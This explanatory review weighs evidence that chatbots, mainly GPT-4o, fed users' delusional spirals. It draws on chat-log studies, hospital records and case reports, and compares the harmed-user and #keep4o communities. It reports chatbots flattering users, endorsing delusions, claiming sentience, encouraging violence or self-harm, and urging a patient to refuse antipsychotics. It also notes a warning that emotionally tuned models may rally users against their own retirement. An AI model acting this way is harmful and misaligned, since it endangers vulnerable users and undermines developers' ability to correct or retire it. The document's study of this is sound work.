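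In a later experiment, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users and had other models write the next reply. Every model behaved better than the original chatbots had, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. This is partly because the team had picked conversations that went badly, so a second attempt would tend to look better even if nothing had changed. The missing instructions and memory, or a different version of GPT-4o, may explain the rest. An expert witness therefore can't reliably recreate what happened to a user by feeding the saved text to a model of the same name.

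### The logs of 19 users

The Stanford team collected its logs between September 2025 and January 2026. Some came through the Human Line, some from people who answered a survey the team had advertised, and some from people whom journalists referred after checking their stories. The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. This makes sense in a study of what delusional conversations look like, but it removes people who could have served as a comparison.

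The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Two users account for 48% of the messages, so the team reported many results as averages that give each user equal weight. The team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to have feelings. It then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to score how well each message matched each code, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages included in the input. A message usually counted as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for sensitive codes such as those about violence.

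To check the model, the researchers judged 560 messages without seeing its scores, with three people reading each one. Agreement between the model and the human majority was moderate (a kappa of 0.57), close to the agreement among the researchers (0.61). The model missed few matches, but the researchers confirmed only 183 of the 299 it had flagged in the sample. The error rate varied greatly between codes.

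| Behaviour | Average share of that speaker's messages | Flags that researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
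| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claimed sentience is the most reliable of these. Chatbots made such claims in all but one of the logs, and every user treated the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The paper gives the number of users who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another. Fifteen is the number who did so in at least five messages, so the 19 may include users who did so less often.

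The figure for grand significance could be far too high, though the researchers also disagreed with one another about that code. The team found some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages (the figure in the paper's introduction is "more than 80%"), but counted remarks as ordinary as "You're on the right track". Without the same count for conversations that ended well, nobody can tell whether 70% is unusual.

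Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, it encouraged or helped with self-harm. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

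The preprint's text also gives 17% for encouragement of violence. This is probably the 16.7% figure for discouragement, rounded and misplaced, because the team's online summary of *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* repeats the 33.3% for encouragement. Even the 33.3% is uncertain, because the two researchers checked all the users' messages but not all the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of ten flags for encouraging violence and three of ten for encouraging self-harm. At that rate, the real shares would be about 10% for violence and 3% for self-harm. They may well be higher, since a flag is more likely to be right when the user has just made a threat. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, so the percentages are based on very few people.

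For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or working with the chatbot on an expansive theory. When working on a theory, they sometimes treated the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Some contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and some lost sleep or money.

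The interviews add some details missing from the logs, especially about lost sleep, but they can't show whether people stopped sleeping because they were chatting or chatted all night because they were already becoming manic. The Stanford team says the accounts matched the logs, which is a good reason to believe the interviewees about what the chatbot wrote. But many of the interviewees were people whose logs the team had analysed, so the interviews don't count as a separate group of cases.

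### Testing who influenced whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs of 19 users from the same research programme to test whether the users' delusions grew by themselves and the chatbot merely echoed them. They used a form of Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one series of events helps to predict another, even after allowing for the other's own past. Here, they tested whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's next message after accounting for the user's earlier messages.

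In the researchers' model, every message that endorses a delusion gives later messages a push, which fades with each turn. The pushes add up to change the log-odds, or the logarithm of the odds, that the next message will also endorse a delusion. For a user's message, the model is

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's starting level, z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier messages, z₂ is the remaining influence of the user's own earlier messages, and the two β values are the strengths of those influences. A similar equation covers the chatbot's messages. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, whereas it would average about 3 if the chatbot had no influence.

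Users had a strong (5.68) but brief effect on the chatbot, which fell by half in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker (1.25) but lasted longer, falling by half in 0.81 turns. After *t* turns, the effects are 5.68e^(−1.51*t*) and 1.25e^(−0.86*t*), and they become equal at about 2.3 turns. By then, either one raises the odds of another delusional message by less than 20%, so a single reply has little lasting effect.

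On average, the accumulated influence of the chatbot's repeated replies raised the odds of a delusional user message by about 46%. The chatbot's earlier messages had a larger effect on its own later ones, roughly tripling the odds. Mehta and colleagues conclude that testers should check both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

The statistics count against the idea that the chatbot only echoes users, but the model that labelled the messages missed about a fifth of users' delusional ones. If a user hints at being chosen for a mission, the labelling model misses the hint, and the chatbot agrees before the user says it openly, the data will make it look as if the chatbot raised the idea first. A sleepless night could also make a whole conversation stranger without showing up in the labels. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded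 causes and labelling errors could affect their results, and they don't present the test as proof of cause.

### Cases that would have happened anyway

Many people develop psychosis every year for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. A typical estimate is about 25 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, although rates differ several-fold between places. At that rate, 800 million ChatGPT users would have

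800,000,000 × 25/100,000 = 200,000 new cases a year

even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. That is about 550 a day, more than the almost 450 stories that the Human Line had gathered by June 2026.

Such a list could arise by coincidence. If 1 in 100 of those 200,000 people happened to be spending hours a day with a chatbot when they fell ill, and 1 in 5 of these reported it to the group, the group would receive 400 sincere reports a year of harm that chatbots had not caused. Both fractions are guesses, but they aren't far-fetched, since someone who is too excited to sleep may well turn to a chatbot for company at night.

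Chatbot companies can take little comfort from the same arithmetic. If ChatGPT caused 10,000 extra cases of psychosis a year, the total among its users would rise by only 5%, and a single hospital probably wouldn't notice the increase.

Unusual details helped identify some drug harms, and spirals have many, such as the belief that one has woken a conscious machine. But people have long built new technology into their delusions. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires. A delusion about ChatGPT is good evidence that ChatGPT shaped what the person believed, but they might have become ill without it and had a different delusion.

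The incidence of psychosis is also the wrong comparison for some of the people on the list. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Allan Brooks gave up his belief after checking it with another chatbot, so he looks more like someone who was badly misled than someone with a psychotic illness. Morrin and colleagues found clear delusions in only slightly more than half of the Human Line reports they analysed. For a case like Brooks's, the relevant background rate is how often corporate recruiters become convinced within three weeks that they can break the world's encryption. Nobody has measured this rate, but it must be very low, and his transcripts show that the original chatbot gave him the assurances that kept him going.

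### What psychiatrists have recorded

Hospital records are useful because the patients in them did not volunteer for a study of chatbot harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Futurism, the records covered roughly 54,000 patients. PsyPost reports that the search, which also caught misspellings such as "ChatGBT", found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening their delusions (11 cases).

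Staff could record chatbot use only if they knew about it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, says in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that some of the increase in cases probably reflects greater awareness among staff. He also thinks many more cases went undetected. Both are plausible, so the records can't show whether the problem is growing.

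For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt, searched the records of 215,712 patients and tried to judge what part the chatbot had played. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described some involvement with AI. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

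Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI. This is weak evidence that chatbots start psychosis in healthy people, because 24 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened had already received outpatient psychiatric treatment. The researchers classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as a "catalyst" of new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The share of first episodes may also be high because doctors ask more about the preceding weeks when they meet someone with psychosis for the first time, and so learn of chatbot use more often.

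Bergson and colleagues say their prevalence of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%. The figures differ more than fivefold and count different things, so the comparison adds little. More basically, neither hospital study recorded how many patients used chatbots without trouble. Without that number, researchers can't tell whether users were more likely than non-users to get worse.

### Timing, dose and recovery

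Investigators of a suspected drug reaction ask whether the drug came before the symptoms, whether a larger dose made them worse, whether they went away when the patient stopped taking it, and whether they returned when she started again. Chatbot cases give some evidence on each question, but it is usually ambiguous.

The timing is most convincing in the case of a Danish student in his twenties. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, did not use drugs, and slept about eight hours a night according to his smartwatch. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded around 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he and the chatbot developed a story about a secret resistance movement, and he came to believe that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. His family noticed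 a marked change in him about eight weeks before his admission.

He told his story to a journalist about six months after leaving hospital, when he read an article about similar cases in the United States. His psychiatrist then read the chat log and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed his delusions. The log dated from before the article, so the article could not have affected it, though it might have changed his memory of the illness. He was also under strain from his thesis and from serious illness in his family, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause.

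In other cases, the illness came before the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had already been diagnosed with psychosis, and was responding poorly to treatment, when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Psychosis can also make people withdraw and talk to a chatbot more, so heavy users may be more ill than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

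The existing evidence on amount of use can't rule this out. In the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users fared worst, but participants chose how long to talk. The Stanford logs range from 125 to 121,415 messages. Since everyone in that sample showed delusions, comparing long and short logs can't show whether the risk of delusions rises with use.

Doctors learn most from stopping a drug when they change nothing else, but in a psychiatric emergency they can't wait to change one thing at a time. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report the case of a 26-year-old medical professional who had no history of psychosis but was taking a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep, she used GPT-4o to look for a digital version of her dead brother. It told her that it could not replace him, but also that "digital resurrection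 tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later, she was agitated and doctors admitted her. They stopped the stimulant, gave her antipsychotics and helped her sleep. After seven days she went home free of delusions, and any of those changes could explain her recovery.

Three months later, she relapsed. She had gone back to ChatGPT, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. This suggests that she could become psychotic without a chatbot agreeing with her. Pierre and colleagues still think the original log shows that ChatGPT helped her first delusions form. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely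 to be the only cause.

A British case gives clearer evidence of a narrower harm. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He slept for about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT told him his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down the possibility that he was manic, even after he reached hospital. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug in the emergency department, citing advice from a chatbot.

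Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his mania, which is surely right. But the man's explanation and the transcript both connect the chatbot with his refusal of treatment. He later agreed to take olanzapine, so it is hard to know how much the delay harmed him. Still, a chatbot could prolong an illness in this way even if it had no part in starting it.

### How agreement can mislead a careful person

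These cases don't explain how mere agreement could produce a belief as strange as the student's. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated ideal Bayesian, a user who changes her confidence in a belief by exactly the amount that each new piece of evidence justifies. The researchers varied how sycophantic the simulated chatbot was, which let them show that sycophancy caused the user to spiral into delusion. This could happen even when the chatbot stated only true facts, because it chose the ones that supported what she already suspected.

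Suppose, for example, that a user thinks there is a 1% chance she has made a great discovery, which is odds of 1 to 99. Ten true facts support the idea, each doubling the odds, and ten count against it, each halving them. If she hears all 20, she ends where she started. If the chatbot mentions only the ten in favour, and she assumes it picked them without regard to her hopes, the odds become 1,024 to 99, and she is 91% sure. She could correct for the selection if she knew how the chatbot chose its facts, but few users can find out.

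The model helps explain how someone without a mental illness could be drawn into a false belief, and why stopping a chatbot from making things up might not be enough. It doesn't show that this happened to any particular user. It also explains only confidence in the belief. A perfect reasoner who thought she had made a great discovery would not stop sleeping or wander around parliament for two days, so psychosis must involve something more.

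### Triggering, worsening and shaping

The evidence is strongest for the claim that chatbots shape the content of delusions. In several logs, the chatbot supplied the theory, the mission or the name of the imaginary force, and the user built on it. One chatbot proposed "Stillness Wave Theory", a new framework for physics, and the user helped develop it. An investigator can check from the log alone whether the chatbot shaped the content of a delusion, without knowing whether the user would have become ill anyway.

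Chatbots have probably also made some existing illnesses worse. The man who refused olanzapine is one example, and psychiatrists in Denmark and Tennessee have independently recorded dozens of patients whose symptoms seemed to worsen with chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that such evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair conclusion about how much chatbots change the risk for users in general, but it seems too strict for individual cases in which a transcript shows the chatbot arguing against treatment and the patient then refuses it.

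It is much less certain whether chatbots trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The cases of the Danish student and the three "catalyst" patients at Vanderbilt are consistent with this, but a few people with no known history will fall ill in any large group of users. More or longer logs from people who were harmed won't settle the question, because they leave out people who had the same conversations and stayed well.

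With users' consent, researchers could link chatbot records to health records and compare first episodes of psychosis among heavy and light users of the same age and psychiatric history. But early psychosis can lead to heavy use, and the records might not show which came first.

A randomised trial would avoid that problem. Mehta and colleagues rule out an experiment because it would be unethical to provoke delusions in people. They are right about that, but a developer could instead test an improvement, so that nobody gets a worse chatbot than the one already on sale. When the developer has a new version that validates users less, it could give that version to a random half of consenting users some months before the rest, and count how many people in each half have a first psychotic episode.

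The trial would have to be enormous by medical standards. If 25 in 100,000 users normally have a first episode each year, and the new version prevented one in five of these, researchers would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference over a year. If it prevented only one in 20, they would need about 24 million in each. No hospital could recruit that many people, but OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and regularly tests new versions on some of them. The harder parts would be getting permission to see people's health records and persuading the company to publish the result.

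## Whose experience do these communities represent?

Nobody has published a trial of that kind, so outsiders still learn about harmed users mostly from people who came forward. To come forward, a person had to notice the harm, connect it with a chatbot, find someone collecting cases and be willing to talk. Some kinds of people are more likely than others to drop out at each step, so the cases a group collects may look quite different from the harm as a whole.

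### From a harmed person to a recorded case

People who are still in a delusion usually don't think a chatbot has harmed them. Allan Brooks told Harrison Dupré that he gets emails from people who have recognised their own spiral, and just as many from people still in one, who insist he was right all along. So about half of these people would see no reason to report anything.

What someone believes also affects whether they ever report it. The Human Line's moderators find that mathematical and scientific delusions can sometimes be disproved, as Gemini helped to do for Brooks, while spiritual and conspiratorial ones are much harder to shift. They have had most success with people who had already begun to doubt. Users' reports about themselves therefore probably overrepresent mathematical and scientific delusions relative to spiritual and conspiratorial ones.

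Relatives partly correct for this because they can report problems that users might never report themselves. For example, the American broadcaster NPR spoke to a woman called Marie whose mother, a spiritual seeker, has grown close to a chatbot.

Relatives can also miss the connection. The English sign-maker who used Grok suspected the chatbot but couldn't make himself understood. According to the Pulitzer Center, his family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. The family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. After he was detained, it took months for anyone to link the episode to Grok. If he hadn't come across an article about Etienne Brisson on a new phone, his psychosis might have remained unexplained.

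When a user dies, somebody else has to find the conversations and decide what they meant. A teenager's parent is more likely to do this than a tenant's landlord, so the known deaths probably under-represent people who lived alone. The family can't ask the user whether a message was a joke or a plan. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's parents quoted selected portions of his chats that need more context. A court can settle such a dispute by reading the whole log, but the public usually sees only the excerpts.

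Press coverage affects who finds the Human Line. Brooks's story in The New York Times brought in the man from upstate New York who wanted to free ChatGPT, and a CNN segment about Brooks brought in a software engineer who believed he was teaching AI models empathy. People recognise themselves most easily in someone similar, so a woman whose chatbot encouraged her to starve herself might watch the same segment and see no connection to her own experience.

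Suppose 1,000 people have mathematical delusions and another 1,000 have spiritual ones. If 40% of the first group recognise the harm and 10% of those find the Human Line, it will hear from 40 people. If only 10% of the second group recognise the harm, and 5% of those find the Human Line because the press rarely features cases like theirs, it will hear from five. In the Human Line's list, mathematical delusions would appear eight times as common as spiritual ones, although the two were equally common.

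Some people stay quiet out of shame even after they find the group. The man from upstate New York uses his middle name in the press because he fears for his job, and a moderator uses a pseudonym because of his divorce. The Hustle reports that about 20 of the 400 or so members attend meetings each week. Journalists and researchers who ask for volunteers probably hear most from the members who attend.

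Researchers' methods further limit whose experience is represented. People who deleted their chats out of embarrassment can't contribute logs, and a research team usually needs logs in a language it can read. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers only English posts about the loss of GPT-4o, while *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports posts from the same campaign in 38 languages.

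Several sources of evidence about spirals also depend on one organisation, the Human Line. It referred most of the people in the Stanford chat-log study, collected the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed and introduced some of the plaintiffs to their lawyers. Some of the people the BBC interviewed were also members. Agreement among these four sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones would be.

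### Members with no history of mental illness

The Human Line's cases are often cited alongside the figure that over 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. If that were true of harmed users generally, chatbots would be a danger to almost anyone. The figure presumably comes from the group itself, since nobody else has records on its members. The group gathers its information from questionnaires that users or their relatives fill in. The questions Patriquin describes are about lost jobs, hospital stays, changes in behaviour and whether the user thinks the AI is conscious, and the answers to these could not establish a psychiatric history.

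It is also unclear whose history the 60% figure describes. Many members are spouses and parents who never had a spiral themselves. A healthy man whose wife had one would count towards the 60% even if she had been ill for years. To describe users' histories, the figure would need to cover only users, including those whose relatives joined in their place.

"No history" can also mean several things. The sign-maker had never been psychotic or manic, but he had diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties. A relative filling in a form could reasonably answer either way, depending on whether they took "history" to mean psychosis or any mental illness. The medical professional who looked for her dead brother in ChatGPT told doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking", which no diagnosis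 would have revealed.

Even a perfect measurement would describe only the people who joined the group. Users with no psychiatric history are more likely to look for an outside cause, whereas users with schizophrenia, or their families, may attribute a new episode to the illness. If only 25% of harmed users had no psychiatric history, but they were five times as likely as the others to join, they would make up (0.25 × 5) / (0.25 × 5 + 0.75), or 62.5%, of the members.

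Evidence from hospitals has the opposite bias, because it comes from people who are already patients. For example, most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use had already been in treatment. Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who treated the medical professional, told PBS that chatbots probably worsen an existing illness much more often than they start a new one, though he has seen a few patients without any substantial earlier problems. He works mainly in a hospital, so his impression has the same bias.

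The 60% figure supports only the modest claim that many people who report a spiral don't think of themselves as having been ill before. In at least one such case, a proper medical examination supported that view. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports that doctors also found no physical illness in the Danish student who thought he could protect Europe from tariffs, and that seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job. One case can't show how common such cases are. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. This would at least provide a medical history instead of a relative's answer on a form.

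Focusing on people who were previously well makes for a more alarming story, but it overlooks people with severe mental illness, who may be the larger group and few of whom speak for themselves in this debate. Hamilton Morrin made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, saying that people with experience of severe mental illness seemed to be missing from OpenAI's safety work.

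### Essure and stimulated reporting

Within a few months, publicity and lawsuits can change who reports a harm. The contraceptive Essure is a good example because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked how many reports mentioned a lawsuit. To implant Essure, a doctor passed two small metal coils through the womb into the fallopian tubes. Scar tissue then grew around the coils and blocked the tubes, which sterilised the woman without surgical cuts. The FDA approved Essure in November 2002.

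Angie Firmalino had heavy bleeding, fatigue and sharp pains after she received Essure coils. Years later, doctors found that one had moved into her womb. In 2011, the year she had them removed, she started a Facebook page called Essure Problems to warn her friends and family. Refinery29 (2016) dates the wider alarm to 2013, when the media noticed the group. By 2017 the group had roughly 30,000 members, according to figures in Type Investigations (2017).

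Women with Essure implants sent most of the reports that the FDA received about the device from 2013 to 2015. From 2016, most came from the manufacturer, Bayer, which had to report the injuries it learned about, including those in lawsuits against it. The FDA's *Problems Reported with Essure* gives the totals and the share of reports that cited litigation.

| Year | Reports | Share citing litigation | Reports not citing litigation (approx.) |
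|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% | 3,200 |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% | 1,600 |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% | 750 |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% | 1,450 |
| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% | 1,370 |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% | 900 |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% | 870 |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% | 590 |

Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of 2018. The next year, as doctors stopped implanting the coils, the number of reports rose two and a half times, while the number that did not cite litigation fell by about half. Someone who saw only the totals would have concluded that the coils had suddenly become more dangerous.

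The litigation also produced duplicate reports. Bayer's lawyers had obtained large numbers of social media posts, and the FDA required the company to review them for possible injuries. Between June 2020 and March 2021, Bayer submitted 57,802 events from these posts, mostly from 2014 to 2016, in separate spreadsheets. A woman could have reported her pain to the FDA, described it to a lawyer and mentioned it in two Facebook threads, and the FDA often could not tell that these accounts came from the same woman.

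Even people using the same database could reach very different counts. In 2016 the consultant Madris Tomes counted 303 reports of fetal deaths among women with Essure, while the FDA had reported five. RAPS explains that the FDA had counted only reports marked as deaths, whereas Tomes also read those marked as injuries or malfunctions and found miscarriages and abortions that the FDA's count had missed. Bayer denied that any deaths had gone unreported. Neither number shows how many of the pregnancies would have ended anyway.

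Many of the later reports also lacked detail. The FDA found that 85% of the reports from 2017 and 2018 mentioned removal of the device, but two thirds of those gave no information about how the woman fared afterwards. Among the rest, the symptoms were recorded as gone in 43%, partly gone in 45% and no better in 12%. The improvement after removal suggests that the coils caused some of the symptoms, but women who felt better may have been more likely to say so, and most of these reports came from lawsuits.

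Comparisons with other women were more informative. Researchers in New York State found that about 2.4% of women who had Essure needed another operation within a year, compared with 0.2% of women who had keyhole sterilisation. A French study of more than 100,000 women also found more gynaecological problems after Essure, but no increase in autoimmune or thyroid disease. A study ordered by the FDA found more pelvic pain and abnormal bleeding among women with Essure.

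The Facebook group was therefore right about some harms, but the evidence for others was much weaker. Its members had complained of pain, bleeding and coils that moved. They had also complained of fatigue, hair loss and weight changes, which are common in women without implants. The FDA's list of problems includes all of these, and the lawsuits increased the number of reports for both the well-founded and the doubtful complaints.

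Essure's withdrawal from the market doesn't show which complaints were right. The FDA restricted sales in April 2018, but Bayer attributed the withdrawal to falling demand. The Hospitalist reports that nearly 39,000 American women made claims and that Bayer agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle 90% of the claims without admitting liability. That is roughly $46,000 per claim, and a company may pay that much to avoid thousands of trials whether or not its product is to blame.

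Chatbot cases could go the same way once law firms start to advertise for clients. The Human Line's list shows no surge so far, but the group could prepare for one by recording when each person first complained, what prompted the complaint and whether a lawyer was already involved. It could also give each affected user a single ID number, so that a wife's report about her husband and his lawsuit aren't counted as two cases.

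### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The Human Line's members want chatbots that flatter people less, but another community fought to keep GPT-4o, the model that had flattered many of them. According to the Pulitzer Center, some users held a funeral when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and 12 continuing lawsuits involved the model as of April.

These users campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 of their posts, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting rose when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August and peaked around its final retirement. Many users were also angry that, from September, OpenAI sometimes switched them to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which one they had chosen.

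Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. Nearly 23,000 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and a post could count under two headings:

- 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship.
- 31% mentioned the way it talked or the quality of its answers.
- 29% argued that users had a right to choose or to fair treatment.
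- 28% said that nothing else could replace it.

Some users described losing GPT-4o as a harm in itself. Lai quotes one who wrote that the model "saved me from anxiety and depression" and another who called its removal traumatic. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, has similar comments, including one from a Japanese user who cried all morning.

In Lai's sample of 1,482 posts, about 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% concerned work that depended on it. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Users also reacted to how OpenAI made the change. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 16 (about 52%) made claims about rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Thirty-one posts is a very small group, but the difference fits Lai's suggestion that taking away the choice helped turn private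 disappointment into a protest.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about what the new models could do. That seems too sweeping, since the business owner had a practical complaint. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement. This is a real worry, because a man in a spiral would very likely sign a petition to save his chatbot. But if every user who praises GPT-4o counts as its victim, no testimony could show that it helped anyone.

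The campaign has the same selection problem as the Human Line. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for an audience. Wu's 6,270 accounts outnumber the Human Line's 450 stories by about 14 to 1, but that doesn't settle the matter, because it is far easier to post a hashtag than to tell a stranger about your time in a psychiatric ward.

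To weigh the two groups' claims, researchers would have to measure both benefits and harms in the same people, including people who joined neither group. OpenAI created one opportunity to do this in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o and then restored it only for paying users. With users' consent, researchers could have compared how sleep, mood, work and hospital admissions changed among paying and non-paying users over the following months. Because paying users differ from others, the comparison would also need data from before the removal.

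A developer could get better evidence the next time it retires a model by randomly choosing which consenting users lose access first. If it already had strong evidence that the model was dangerous, it would have to withdraw it from everyone immediately. Otherwise, it could compare users who lost the model with those who still had it, to see whether the first group was lonelier after a week, whether they had recovered after two months, and whether fewer of them were hospitalized.

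The results would still require a value judgement. Suppose that, among a million users, keeping the old model causes 100 extra psychiatric admissions, and removing it takes a real comfort away from 50,000 people. Removing it is better only if one admission is worse than 500 such losses. People could reasonably disagree about that, and a survey of either community would give a predictable answer.

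The two communities' demands may conflict less than they seem to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the complaint that newer models were colder and found that their empathy had not changed. Independent ratings of empathy might miss what a user valued after a year of conversations, but they suggest that a chatbot can be kind without telling someone he is a prophet. The Human Line's members also have no obvious reason to oppose longer notice of a model's retirement or a way to save old conversations. The conflict is hardest to avoid when users want the chatbot to agree with them, not just to be kind.

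### Money and lawyers

Patient groups often take money from companies with an interest in what they say. In 2017 Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported that, of 104 of the largest American patient organisations, at least 83% received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. In a survey of a broader range of American groups the same year, about two thirds had industry funding, and about one in eight got more than half of their income from industry. A group that depends on a drug company may still report side effects honestly, but it has a reason to press harder for access to new drugs than for warnings about old ones.

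The Human Line's known interests run in the opposite direction. Brisson and his vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, told Patriquin that they had put in $65,000 of their savings by November 2025 and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. In mid-2026 Brisson told The Hustle that money from his earlier businesses could keep the group going for about another year and a half, after which he would need another source of revenue. Neither account mentions money from AI companies or law firms.

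The group's ties to lawyers are closer. Brisson recalled that his first reaction to his uncle's crisis was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of lawsuits over one product. In the month he founded the group, he approached Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit in Washington. Her organisation later filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, some for people the Human Line had referred. Brooks is a plaintiff in one of these lawsuits. He is also the group's first employee and leads its moderators, and his story has drawn in many other members.

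This gives Brooks a financial interest in the claim that ChatGPT caused his crisis, which is a reason for caution about his recollections. It matters much less for his transcripts, which he offered to OpenAI before he sued. The greater risk is that the group's mix of cases becomes skewed. Lawyers look for clients with severe losses and few other explanations for them, so if the group came to depend on legal referrals, its best-documented cases would increasingly involve people with no psychiatric history.

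The Hustle reports that OpenAI and Google helped fund the Stanford chat-log study. The results reflected poorly on chatbots, so there is no sign that the funding softened them. But companies can also influence a field by choosing which studies to pay for, and a comparison between harmed users and similar users who stayed well would need company data as well as company money.

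## What makes companies and regulators act on such evidence?

Even when an affected community documents a harm well, someone with power over the product still has to act. Recognition means that a company, regulator, court or profession accepts that a reported harm is real and calls for a response. People disagree about whether recognition follows good evidence or pressure from newspapers, courts and voters. The answer affects whether a group like the Human Line should spend its money on better forms and complete chat logs or on lawyers and publicity. Waiting times alone don't show which view is right. Long Covid patients were meeting the World Health Organization about three months after naming their illness, while people with severe paroxetine withdrawal waited 17 years for official guidance to change.

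### AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

In the 1980s AIDS was almost always fatal, and American patients had very few drugs to try. Activists blamed the FDA for keeping promising drugs from dying people. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes how more than a thousand protesters gathered at the agency's headquarters on 11 October 1988, some lying down with mock tombstones. Police arrested about 200. Many of the protesters belonged to ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power.

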